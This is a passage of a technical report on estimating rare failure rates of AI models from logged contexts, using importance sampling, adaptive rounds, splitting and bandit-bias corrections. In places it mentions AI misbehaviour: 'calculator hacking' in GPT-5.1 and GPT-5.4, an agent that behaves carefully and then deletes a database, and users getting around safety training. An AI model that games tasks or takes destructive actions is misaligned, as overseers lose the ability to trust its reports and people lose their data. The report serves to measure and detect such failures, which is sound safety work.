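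Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. Using the predictor, the researchers chose a version that failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. The last version was not the safest, which suggests that the newest of a developer's release candidates may not be the safest either.

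### What the savings depended on

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a case where the probability of failure is g(x)h(a), with g depending only on the situation x and h only on the agent a. The predictor then needs to learn only g, and an agent that fails r times as often provides r times as many examples of failure. They acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the weaker agents' failures.

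The weaker agents were earlier stages of the same training run, doing the same task. Two releases of a language model can differ much more, and so can the requests users send them. The simulators also recorded every failure without error. The lower of the two failure rates was about 1 in 110,000, which is still high compared with the rates that motivate this method.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their sampling covered the different kinds of failure well, because their estimates were accurate and seriously undersampling any kind would have made the variance extremely large. They could check the accuracy because they had measured the true failure rates with 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. A developer with a single run and no known true rate can't make the same argument, since a typical run looks accurate even when the true variance is high. An estimate can also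 miss up to two thirds of the failures and still be within a factor of three of the true rate, the limit Uesato and colleagues used for accuracy, although their predictor kept its advantage under stricter and looser limits.

The paper describes two safeguards. The first is in the humanoid predictor, which compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones in its training data and assigns a higher risk to poses unlike any in that data. A developer could score unfamiliar conversations as riskier in the same way. The second is to run random testing alongside the guided estimate and use the random result if it finds several failures. This takes at most twice as many tests as random testing alone, but it can't correct the guided estimate when the failures that estimate misses are too rare for random testing to find.

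Later work on robots and other autonomous systems uses related techniques. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) guides sampling with a surrogate, a model that takes little compute and predicts where the system fails. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) changes the proposal according to the system's current state. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a defensive mixture for a robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. Without the mixture, observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 episodes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses a defensive mixture for language models and adjusts the proposal as failures appear.

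### Searching for dangerous inputs

A risk score can only choose among contexts already in the log. Wu and Hilton instead generated new inputs for transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings, such as hexadecimal digits, Python code or English words, with each token drawn independently. They estimated the probability that a particular rare token would be the model's top-scoring next token.

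Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions to measure the true rates. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so few that random sampling would probably not find even one example.

Their first importance sampling method uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the rare output's score. If p(x) is the token's original probability at that position and s(x) is its estimated effect, the method draws it with probability proportional to

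p(x) · e^(s(x)/T),

where a smaller T favours the dangerous tokens more strongly. It treats the positions as independent, so it can miss events that require a particular combination, such as two matching tokens at the end. The second method scores the whole input and explores by changing one token at a time, which allows it to find such combinations.

Both methods were more accurate than random sampling and two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations without finding an example. The gradient method did better on the smaller models, and the step-by-step search did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

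The comparison may overstate how accurate the raw estimates were. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. A developer has no true rates to fit such a formula to. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that importance sampling over inputs often finds no examples of the rarest tokens, so the estimate is zero.

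Importance sampling requires finding failures, and some failures are practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

Using Wu and Hilton's methods on conversations would also require the probability of every input they generate. They suggest using a separate generative model as the input distribution. A developer could train such a model on its logs, but the estimate would then apply to the messages this model generates, and would miss any rare kind of request the model failed to reproduce. Choosing logged contexts by risk score avoids this problem, because each context's probability in the log is 1/N.

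### How YouTube measures rule-breaking videos

Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* describes how YouTube uses risk-based sampling to estimate the share of videos, or of views, that break its rules. Reviewers can label only a small sample, and a uniform sample often contains no examples of the rarer kinds of violation. YouTube therefore uses a classifier's score to set each video's chance of entering the sample.

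Each video either breaks a rule or doesn't, but the classifier's score doesn't fully determine which. Given only the score, each video has some probability of being bad, and Liu derives the square-root rule for that probability. The rule therefore also applies to a model that always gives the same response to the same prompt, as long as the risk score is imperfect.

The classifier's score is usually not a real probability, because its training data contain a higher share of bad videos than the site does. YouTube's analysts can use past samples to estimate the share of bad videos at each score, weighting the videos to undo the earlier sampling. If they divide the scores into groups and the past samples contain no bad videos from one group, its estimated risk is zero and the next sample will skip it. A developer would make the same mistake by assigning zero risk to contexts in which older models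 never failed. Merging groups or fitting a smooth curve avoids this, and so does a defensive mixture, which draws part of the sample uniformly. Liu recommends a uniform share between 0.1 and 0.5.

If reviewers look at the highest-scoring videos first, the unlabelled ones will mostly have low scores, and ignoring them biases the estimate. Calculating the rate within each score group and weighting each group by its known share corrects for this, provided the unlabelled videos are otherwise typical of their group. They won't be if bad videos take longer to judge and so are more likely to go unlabelled. A developer could face the same problem if replays that go wrong are more likely to crash before they are graded.

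Liu also demonstrates the misleading standard error from the two-group example in a simulation with 1,000 samples. When a run found no bad items in the low-risk group, the standard error was on average 40 per cent too small. Oversampling the high-risk group makes such runs more common because it leaves fewer samples for the low-risk group.

In practice, YouTube more than tripled the number of violating videos in its samples and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30 per cent. Narrowing an interval by 30 per cent would otherwise take about twice as many reviews, so the gain was much smaller than in the simulators. Liu notes that the gain depends on how well the classifier separates good videos from bad ones. It can also decline over time, as people learn to upload videos that the classifier misses. Users who try to get around a language model's safety training could make a risk score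 outdated in the same way.

### Failures where the older models were safe

The main objection to a score trained on old failures is that the new model may fail in contexts where the older ones were safe. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a score trained on GPT-5's failures would have had no examples of it. The contexts that trigger it probably look harmless, so most of the replays would have gone to other contexts.

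The obvious remedy is to check random conversations from the low-risk group, as the worked example does with its 5,000 low-risk replays. The next table keeps the high-risk group unchanged and raises the failure rate in the low-risk group.

| Low-risk failure rate | True θ, per 100,000 | Chance that 5,000 checks find nothing | Usual estimate if they find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1.0 | 99.95% | about right |
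| 1 in 100,000 | 2.0 | 95% | half the true rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 61% | an eleventh of the true rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 101 | 0.7% | a hundredth of the true rate |

The checks would almost certainly reveal a low-risk failure rate of 1 in 1,000. They would usually miss a rate that doubles θ, and more often than not miss one that multiplies it by eleven. If the checks found nothing in any of these cases, the developer would see about 50 high-risk failures and calculate a standard error of about 14 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, finding nothing in 5,000 checks rules out only low-risk rates above about 6 in 10,000, which is 60 times the original θ.

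If conversations in the low-risk group fail once in 100,000, the developer needs to check about 300,000 of them at random to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. Counting failures in a random sample of all conversations takes the same number of checks when the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. Oversampling therefore reduces the number of checks needed to measure the failures that the score can predict, but not the number needed to rule out failures that it can't.

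A check also works only if someone recognises the failure. At GPT-5.4's real rate of 35.2 per 100,000, calculator hacking would appear about 1.8 times on average in 5,000 random replays, and about one such sample in six would contain no cases. Auditors looking for unknown behaviours could easily overlook one or two cases. If they need 10, as Williams and colleagues assumed, 5,000 random replays are enough only for new behaviours that occur at least about four times in 1,000 responses.

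The developer might do better by making the new model fail more often during the checks. It could replay low-risk contexts with a modified version of the new model, like those Angell and colleagues used, and multiply each failure's context weight by its response weight. If the modified version failed once in 100 low-risk responses, 5,000 checks would produce about 50 failures, and these would come from the new model's own weaknesses instead of an older model's. Nobody has published a test of this combination, and it would have the same problems as any other use of modified models.

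## Updating the sampling from round to round

A risk score trained on older models' failures is only a first guess at where the new model will fail. After a few thousand replays, the developer also has some of the new model's own failures and can use them to improve the score before replaying more contexts. Statisticians call this adaptive importance sampling.

### The procedure

The following version starts from the old models' risk score:

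1. Turn the score into a selection probability for each logged context, and mix in a fixed share of uniform sampling.
2. Draw a round of contexts with these probabilities, and have the new model respond to each one.
3. Grade the responses, and store each verdict with the context's selection probability in that round.
4. Refit the risk score to all the verdicts so far.
5. Calculate new selection probabilities, keep the uniform share, and return to step 2.

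After any round, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ h(c, x) · D(c)/q_t(c),

where the sum runs over all n replays so far and q_t is the proposal for the round in which each replay took place. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, use the same loop to decide which items people should label. They recommend small rounds, because the proposal then improves sooner, but small rounds also limit how many people can label at once.

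### Two rounds with numbers

Suppose a log has two risky groups of contexts: questions about drug doses and tasks in which an agent deletes files. Each makes up 0.1 per cent of the log. Older models failed on 1.6 per cent of the dose questions and 0.1 per cent of the deletion tasks. The new model fails on 0.1 per cent of the dose questions and 1 per cent of the deletion tasks. If it never fails elsewhere, its overall failure rate θ is 11 in a million.

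The developer replays 20,000 contexts per round. It picks half of them uniformly and divides the second half between the two groups by the square-root rule. The old failure rates differ by a factor of 16, so in the first round dose questions get four times as much of the second half as deletion tasks. The table shows the case where failures appear about as often as expected.

| Group | Round 1 replays | Round 1 failures | Round 2 replays | Round 2 failures |
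|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose questions | 8,010 | 8 | 2,410 | 2 |
| Deletion tasks | 2,010 | 20 | 7,610 | 76 |
| Everything else | 9,980 | 0 | 9,980 | 0 |

In round 1, dose questions make up 0.1 per cent of the log and about 40 per cent of the replays, so each failure on a dose question has a weight of 0.0025. Each failure on a deletion task has a weight of 0.01. The weights sum to 0.219, and dividing by 20,000 gives an estimated failure rate of 10.9 in a million.

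The developer now sees that deletion tasks fail about ten times as often as dose questions, so it gives deletion tasks about 3.2 times as many of the targeted replays. Round 2 gives an estimate of 10.8 in a million. The relative error of a single round falls from 21 per cent to 12 per cent with the same number of replays. The developer would expect 0.44 failures in 40,000 uniform replays.

Recording the selection probabilities matters because they change from round to round. If the developer weighted the round 1 failures with the round 2 probabilities, its round 1 estimate would be about 6 in a million, roughly half the true rate.

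The simple average of the two rounds has an error of 12 per cent, barely better than round 2 alone, because it gives the noisier round equal weight. Treating all 40,000 replays as one sample from a mixture of the two proposals, as with logs from several older models, would reduce the error to about 10 per cent. But the second proposal depends on the first round's results, which makes the mixture estimate harder to analyse, so Marchant and Rubinstein use the simple average.

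### Rare classes and a fixed labelling budget

Marchant and Rubinstein wanted to measure how well classifiers perform when one class is extremely rare. For example, a program that looks for the same product in two shops' catalogues must compare a huge number of pairs, very few of which match. People have to label the pairs, so the cost depends on the number of labels.

Their method needs a model that predicts the labels of unlabelled items. They sort the items into 256 bins by the classifier's score and make the bins the leaves of a binary tree with eight levels. For each class, the model estimates what share of that class's items goes each way at every branch, starting from values based on the classifier's scores. A new label updates the estimates at all the branches that lead to its bin, so it also changes the predictions for neighbouring bins. This helps when most bins contain no labelled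 example of the rare class. A developer could sort contexts by risk score in the same way.

The method also keeps the predictions above a minimum value, so that every item that could affect the result has some chance of selection. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that, with this minimum, the estimate is consistent and asymptotically normal. If each item has one fixed label, the proposal also approaches the best possible one.

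They tested the method on seven datasets with 2,000 labels each and repeated every experiment 1,000 times. They estimated the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are true positives with the share of all positives that the classifier flags. Their method had the lowest mean squared error, or tied for the lowest, on six of the seven datasets. On a product-matching dataset with about 1,075 non-matches for every match, uniform and ordinary stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that oversampled likely matches. Since this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, uniform sampling would need roughly ten times as many labels to be as accurate.

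Much of that gain came from oversampling rather than from adapting the sampling between rounds. When the classifier's scores were already accurate, importance sampling with a fixed proposal did about as well. Adaptation is therefore most useful to a developer whose new model fails on different inputs than the earlier models did.

The rarest class in these tests made up about one item in 3,400, and every item had a fixed label. Marchant and Rubinstein also describe a version for labels that vary, as a language model's verdicts do. This version estimates the average for each bin, but they did not test it.

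### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues used to choose among modified models, can also adjust the probabilities of inputs. It searches a simple family of proposal distributions for the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal.

The calculation is easy if the proposal picks each feature of the input independently. The new probability of a value is its weighted share of the failures found so far:

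new probability of a value = (sum of weights of failures with that value)/(sum of weights of all failures).

A round may contain only a few failures, so the method usually moves each probability only part of the way towards its new value. Suppose a value starts with a probability of 5 per cent but accounts for 86 per cent of the failures by weight in every round. If each round moves the probability a tenth of the remaining distance towards 86 per cent, it reaches 13 per cent after one round and 58 per cent after ten.

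*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applies this method, with ten rounds and steps of that size, to grade-school maths problems. "Five nines" means 99.999 per cent accuracy. The researchers made about 100,000 versions of each of nine problems by changing the names and numbers. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered several times, and the researchers counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong.

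The failures were highly concentrated in particular versions of each problem. On one problem, 82 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. On another, 86 per cent of Qwen's failures came from versions with a ratio in which the amount of water was 1, which led the model to convert units unnecessarily.

For intervals of equal width, the savings over uniform sampling ranged from none to 156-fold, after counting the samples used to learn the proposal. Most were above twofold, but only Gemini on a single problem had savings above about 17-fold. There, the saving rose from 2.75-fold with 8 answers per vote to 156-fold with 16. Voting removes random mistakes, so the remaining failures are on inputs that the model consistently gets wrong, which are easier to target. A developer whose model gives each user a single answer can expect smaller savings.

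The study also distinguished models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one problem, the estimated failure rates were 254 in a million for gpt-oss-20b, 328 for Gemini and 614 for Qwen. But these rates are well above the five-nines rate of 10 in a million, and the researchers left out cases with too few failures to estimate. They also reported savings for the best settings among those whose intervals proved reliable when checked against the known failure rate. A developer would have to choose settings without knowing that rate.

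This version of the method uses only failures to update the sampling, so it can't improve the sampling until it finds one. With a failure rate of one in a million and rounds of 10,000 inputs, the first round would contain no failures 99 per cent of the time. The old models' risk score can make the first failures easier to find. The developer would also have to describe its contexts by features such as topic, language and tools, because real conversations don't follow fill-in-the-blank templates.

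### Reaching a rare event in stages

If a score can measure how close a response is to failure, the developer can approach the failure gradually. Multilevel splitting sets a series of increasingly severe thresholds and multiplies the chances of passing each one:

θ = P(level 1) · P(level 2 given level 1) · … · P(failure given the last level).

A rate of one in a million could be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method discards the samples below the next threshold, copies the rest to restore the original number, and changes the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold. With 1,000 samples at each step, the relative error would be about 23 per cent if all the samples were independent. Counting failures directly would need about 18.5 million samples for the same error. In practice, the copies resemble each other, so the error is larger.

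Splitting is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a set of samples through a series of distributions. At each step, the method multiplies each sample's weight by the ratio of the sample's probability under the next distribution to its probability under the current one. It then resamples, copying samples with high weights and dropping those with low weights, and alters the copies so that they differ. The average ratio at each step measures the fraction of total probability that remains, and the product of these averages gives the final probability.

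Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard thresholds with a gradual penalty. Let s(z) be how far a simulated situation z is from failure, with s = 0 for a failure. Their intermediate distributions are proportional to

p(z) · e^(−βs(z)).

At β = 0 the sampling distribution is the ordinary one, and as β grows it concentrates on failures. The method uses the current samples to choose each new β, and uses the gradient of the safety measure to move the samples towards failure. It estimates each change in total probability using samples from the distributions before and after the step, which works well only if the two overlap. To increase the overlap, it trains a neural network to map each distribution to roughly the same bell-shaped one. It has been applied to rocket design and autonomous navigation. Simulated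 situations have continuous settings that can change slightly, whereas text changes one whole token at a time.

### Why the path from an old model to a new one is difficult

A developer might hope to move the old model's responses to the new model in small steps. For a fixed context, with q for the old model and p for the new one, the usual path is

π_β(x) ∝ q(x)^(1−β) · p(x)^β,

with β rising from 0 to 1. Each step changes the weights only slightly. But if the developer only reweights the responses, the small ratios multiply to p(x)/q(x), the same weight as before. Resampling doesn't help by itself either, because it only copies responses already in the log. The benefit has to come from moving the samples, so that they gradually become more like the new model's responses.

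Changing a whole response is hard because a new early word usually makes the rest unlikely, and rewriting everything after that word may remove the failure. Sampling new responses directly from π_β is no easier, because each token's probability depends on how well the two models agree about everything that could follow.

The path from the old model to the new one can at first make a failure's opening less likely, even when both models produce that opening equally often. Suppose responses are two tokens long and each model starts with A half the time and B half the time. After A, the models give the second token the same probabilities. After B, the old model chooses X 99 per cent of the time and Y 1 per cent, and the new model does the reverse. Halfway along the path, each response is weighted by the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two models. The weights total 0.5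 for responses starting with A and 0.5 × 2√(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.1, for those starting with B. If the new failure is BY, only about 17 per cent of samples from the halfway distribution therefore start with the token it needs.

The developer would have to sum over every possible continuation at every token to calculate these probabilities exactly for a long response. Blending the two models token by token avoids this sum but gives a different distribution, in which A and B remain equally likely. Correcting this difference requires another weight for each token, and the product of these weights again becomes more variable as responses get longer.

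### Splitting partial responses

The 2026 methods for language models don't use a path between releases. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples every token from the target model, so it needs no probability ratios. The method starts many responses to one prompt, pauses them every few tokens and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies responses in groups with few responses and drops some from groups with many, keeping each group's total weight the same.

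Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished responses have turned hostile. The method might continue 50 copies from the hostile group, each weighted 0.0004, and 50 from the rest, each weighted 0.0196. If 5 of the hostile copies end as failures and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002. Poor grouping doesn't bias the estimate but can make it much noisier.

A toxicity classifier is not very informative when a response is only a few words long. The researchers therefore grouped responses by the model's internal activations early on and switched to the classifier later. They tested this on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, in 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. For one prompt, about a million ordinary samples gave a toxicity rate of 12.4 per million.

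| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation between runs | Efficiency relative to counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, activations then classifier | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, classifier only | 18.6 | 47.9 | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13.7 | 43.1 | 0.5 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 16.7 | 37.2 | 0.6 |

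The paper gives the efficiency only for weighted ensembles. The last two figures come from applying the same formula to the paper's standard deviations. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo trains a guide to predict which unfinished responses will become failures, then uses it to steer, reweight and resample them.

Only the first method in the table was more efficient than counting, by a factor of just over two. The averages don't show which method is most accurate, because the reference rate comes from only 13 toxic stories and so has a relative error of about 28 per cent.

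On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble's average estimates were off by 14 to 26 per cent in three categories, compared with 31 to 129 per cent for Angell and colleagues' method. These tests used five runs and failure rates between 0.25 and 3.8 per cent, high enough to measure by counting failures.

### Splitting prompts and activations

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to the prompts instead. A fixed formula turns a short list of random numbers into the tokens of each prompt. Changing the numbers slightly produces a related prompt, and the original distribution of the numbers is known exactly. The method keeps the prompts that lead to the longest or most repetitive responses, changes their numbers slightly, and repeats the process.

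The method needs only prompts and responses, so Eshra and colleagues could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the resulting probabilities are for artificial prompts rather than what users type, and the researchers warn against reading them as deployment rates. A developer can't easily make the same small changes to a logged conversation, because nobody knows how probable the altered conversation would be in real use.

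*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* splits the activations in a model's last layer, rather than prompts or responses. It fits a smooth distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, then moves samples from that distribution towards the region where a chosen token becomes the model's top choice. This produced non-zero estimates where searches over text often found no example. However, the fitted distribution differs from the true one, and more sampling can't remove the resulting error. The tests covered only transformers with one, two and four layers, and each event was the output of a single token.

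On these models, the method was generally more accurate than the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The earlier method could score better when underestimates counted far more heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

### What each method needs

| Method | Samples it changes | Graded score needed | Token probabilities needed | Access to the model's internals |
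|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | Inputs | No, if failures appear early | No | No |
| Marchant and Rubinstein | Choice of items to label | No, but a risk score helps at the start | No | No |
| Prompt splitting | Artificial prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted ensemble | Unfinished responses | Yes, or activations | No | Only to group by activations |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Unfinished responses | Yes, to train the guide | Yes | Depends on the guide |
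| Activation splitting | Activations | Yes, from the token scores | Yes | Yes |
| Neural bridge sampling | Simulator settings | Yes, with gradients | No | Gradients, or a substitute model |

The first two methods fit a log of contexts best, because they need only replays and verdicts. A developer could combine either one with a weighted ensemble. The risk score would be used to choose contexts, and splitting would be applied to the new model's responses to each one. Each failure's weight would then be its context weight times its weight from splitting. None of these studies tested this combination.

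### How the sampling can lock onto the first failure

Adapting the sampling to failures already found turns up more of the same kind and can leave other kinds unseen. Suppose a log has two risky groups, each making up 0.1 per cent of contexts, and the new model fails on 1 per cent of each, so its true failure rate is 20 in a million. The old risk score is not raised for either group, so the first round replays 50,000 contexts drawn uniformly at random. This round has a 48 per cent chance of finding failures in exactly one group.

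The developer then devotes half of the next round to that group and finds about 250 more failures there. The round gives an estimate of about 10 in a million, half the true rate, with a calculated error of 6 per cent. The round also includes about 25 contexts from the other group, but the chance that any of them fails is only 22 per cent. Without adaptation, the chance would have been 39 per cent. If the developer had kept only a tenth of the replays uniform, the chance would have been 5 per cent, and finding the other group would have taken about 20 more rounds on average.

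The cross-entropy method can make some failures harder to find when inputs have many features. With the step size in the five-nines study, a value that never appears among the sampled failures keeps about 35 per cent of its original probability after ten rounds, and a failure that needs four such values keeps only about 1.5 per cent. A defensive share of 10 per cent raises the latter figure to about 11 per cent, but the failure is still harder to find than under uniform sampling.

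Splitting can discard a run before its failure becomes visible. An agent that works carefully for 50 steps and deletes a database on the last one would get a low severity score until the end. The method would drop most such runs early and concentrate on runs where the agent misbehaves openly.

Changing the definition of failure causes a similar problem. Liu, Didier and colleagues reused samples from one experiment after lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference rate from 44 to 289 per million. Angell and colleagues' method and twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave estimates about 60 per cent too low, because their proposals had concentrated on the original failures. Weighted ensemble estimates were off by 1 to 14 per cent. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing more of the original distribution into the proposal when the samples may later be used for another purpose.

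Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo replay logged stretches of driving in a simulator to look for near-accidents. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, they note that importance sampling based heavily on known failures is poor at finding new ones. Their method represents each stretch as 12 numbers and predicts its safety from similar stretches. It next simulates stretches whose predicted safety is uncertain and that resemble many others, so it also explores kinds of driving with no known failures.

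They report that, on 44,911 logged stretches, the method found ten times as many problems as either uniform or importance sampling, and that its variance was one-fifteenth that of uniform sampling and one-sixth that of importance sampling. A developer could apply the same rule to logged conversations, but yes-or-no verdicts would provide less information than the time to collision, which Waymo's simulator measures on every drive. The method also assumes that similar contexts carry similar risks, so it could miss a failure that depends on one unusual word.

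## Whether the bias from changing the sampling vanishes

When a developer changes the sampling between rounds, the later replays depend on which failures turned up earlier. The usual proof that importance sampling is unbiased assumes independent draws from one fixed proposal, so it doesn't directly apply. How the developer averages the results determines whether this dependence causes a bias and whether more replays remove it.

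| How the developer averages | Bias with n replays | Bias as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each failure by the proposal that drew it | None | None |
| Use the same weights, but divide by their sum | Small if the weights have a cap | Vanishes like 1/n |
| Weight each failure by the mixture of all rounds' proposals | Usually some | Proved to vanish for a modified procedure |
| Take each group's failure fraction and combine them by group size | Usually downward | Vanishes if sampling of every group continues |
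| Divide all failures by all replays | Usually large | Remains |

### Weighting by the proposal in force

Let q_j be the proposal for the j-th replay, which the developer may choose after seeing all the earlier verdicts, and let f(c) again be the probability that the new model fails in context c. A failure in the j-th replay adds D(c)/q_j(c) to the total, and a good response adds nothing. Once the earlier verdicts are known, q_j is a fixed distribution, so the expected contribution of the j-th replay is

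Σ q_j(c) · [D(c)/q_j(c)] · f(c) = Σ D(c) f(c) = θ.

The proposal distribution cancels, so each term has expected value θ whatever the earlier verdicts were, and hence also on average over all possible histories. The mean of n such terms is therefore exactly unbiased for any n the developer fixes in advance, however small.

*Stochastic adaptation of importance sampler* (Lian, 2007) notes that this cancellation lets the proposal depend on earlier samples in almost any way. *Asymptotic optimality of adaptive importance sampling* (Delyon and Portier, 2018) proves the result on the condition that every proposal gives each possible failure a nonzero probability. The developer can choose the next proposal by a formula, a neural network or intuition, as long as it fixes the probabilities before the draw and records them.

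The running total of the errors is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next change is zero whatever has happened so far, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The errors of different replays can depend on each other, but they are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

variance of the estimate = (1/n²) Σ E[V(q_j)], where V(q) = Σ D(c)² f(c)/q(c) − θ².

The estimate is consistent if this variance tends to zero, which it does if V(q_j) never exceeds some fixed limit. A defensive mixture with a uniform share of λ caps the weights, so V(q_j) is at most θ/λ and the variance is at most θ/(λn), however badly the developer adapts the rest of the mixture. *Safe and adaptive importance sampling* (2019) allows the share to shrink over time, as long as it shrinks more slowly than log(n)/n. A share of 1/√n meets this condition. After a million replays it is 0.1 per cent, while log(n)/n is about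 0.0014 per cent.

Delyon and Portier also prove that the estimate is asymptotically normal if V(q_j) converges to a fixed value and the weights are not too extreme, which a cap ensures. The limiting variance is the same as if the developer had used the final proposal from the start. *A framework for adaptive Monte-Carlo procedures* (2010) gives a similar result for methods that tune a parameter as they go. If the sampling concentrates on different groups in different runs, V(q_j) may not converge to the same value each time. The estimate is then still unbiased but may not be asymptotically normal.

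### Drawing again only after a failure

A developer that divides its log into groups could skip the weights and use the stratified estimate, which combines the groups' failure fractions according to their shares of the log. This estimate is unbiased if the developer fixes the number of replays per group in advance, but the fractions are biased if those numbers depend on earlier verdicts.

An example with three replays shows why. The developer replays one context from group A and one from group B. It takes the third replay from A if A's first replay failed, and from B otherwise. Suppose A's failure rate, a, is 0.1.

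| Verdicts in group A | Probability | A's failure fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Good, so no second replay | 0.90 | 0 |
| Failure, then good | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Failure, then failure | 0.01 | 1 |

The expected failure fraction for A is a(1 + a)/2, which is 0.055, little more than half the true rate. For rarer failures it approaches half the true rate. The fraction is too low because a second replay follows only if the first fails, and the second usually halves the fraction. When the first replay goes well, the fraction stays at zero. The fraction for B is unbiased, because the decision to replay B again depends only on A's verdict.

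Random selection with recorded probabilities removes the bias. Suppose the developer replays A again with probability 0.9 after a failure and 0.1 after a good response. The raw fraction is still too low, at 0.064 on average. But the developer can instead divide a second-round failure by the probability of that replay, count zero if it did not replay A, and average the two rounds. The expected result of the second round is

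0.1 × 0.9 × (0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.1/0.1) = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1,

which is the true rate. Under the original rule, no weight could have corrected the second round, because after a good response the probability of replaying A was zero.

The correction makes the estimate noisier because a second-round failure after a good first response counts as 10. With so few replays, the weighted estimate has a root-mean-square error of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for the biased fraction. Weighting becomes worthwhile with larger samples, since more replays reduce chance errors but may not reduce bias.

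Dividing all failures by all replays is a much worse mistake, and it usually errs in the other direction. In the earlier example of dose questions and deletion tasks, two rounds produced 106 failures in 40,000 replays, or 2,650 in a million, when the true rate was 11 in a million. If the developer kept sampling with the second round's proposal, the raw fraction would converge to Σ q(c) f(c), or about 3,900 in a million, so more replays would not remove the bias.

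### The direction and size of the bias within groups

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the downward bias in the three-replay case is general under two conditions. First, other things being equal, a higher average so far must never make a group less likely to be chosen. Second, when the procedure does not choose a group, that group's results must not affect which of the others it chooses. Under these conditions, every group's sample average is too low in expectation, unless the number of draws from the group doesn't depend on its own results.

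They had clinical trials and website experiments in mind, where a high average means a promising treatment, but for a developer looking for failures it means a dangerous group. A developer that gives more replays to groups with more failures will usually meet both conditions, so it will tend to underestimate every group's failure rate, and the new model will seem safer than it is.

Nie and colleagues also work out the bias when the third draw goes to the group with the higher average and ties go to the first group. With failure rates a and b, the bias is −½a(1 − a)b for the first group and −½b(1 − b)(1 − a) for the second. If both rates are 10 per cent, these are −0.0045 and −0.0405. The second group's bias is nine times as large only because of the rule for ties. When failures are rare, groups usually tie at zero, so even the order in which they are listed can affect the bias.

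In simulations, the bias did not always vanish. A greedy rule, which always draws from the group with the highest average, can permanently stop sampling the best group after an unlucky start. Under this rule, the bias of that group's average levelled off instead of shrinking to zero. With a rule that kept returning to neglected groups, the bias for the best group soon approached zero. The uniform share of a defensive mixture also keeps neglected groups in the sampling. Another remedy is to use separate data for choosing groups and for estimating. The developer could replay two contexts at each step, choose the next group using only the first verdict, and calculate the failure fraction using only the second.

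Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate how large the bias is. They study algorithms for bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. One standard algorithm, UCB1, chooses the option with the largest value of

average so far + √(2 log t/n),

where t is the total number of draws and n is the number from that option. The second term favours options that the algorithm has rarely tried. After T draws, the bias measured in standard errors shrinks only like 1/√(log T), except for a single best option, where it shrinks much faster. Going from 1,000 draws to a million reduces it by only about 30 per cent.

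The bias matters most when several options tie for the best, as would two risky groups that each fail 1 per cent of the time. But by Wang and colleagues' formula, the bias for two such groups after a million draws would be only about 2 per cent of a standard error, because UCB1 explores so much. With half a million draws from each group, the exploration term is still about 0.7 percentage points, so the algorithm would barely favour a group that fails 1 per cent of the time over one that fails 0.5 per cent of the time. Doubling the exploration term halves the bias, measured in standard errors, but quadruples the draws that go to less productive options. A developer that steers faster towards failures should therefore expect more bias in unweighted averages.

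UCB1 also isn't random, so at each step most options have zero probability of being selected. Wang and colleagues point out that inverse-probability weights can't correct such data. A developer that wants to correct for its own steering should therefore choose contexts at random, even if the probabilities are very unequal.

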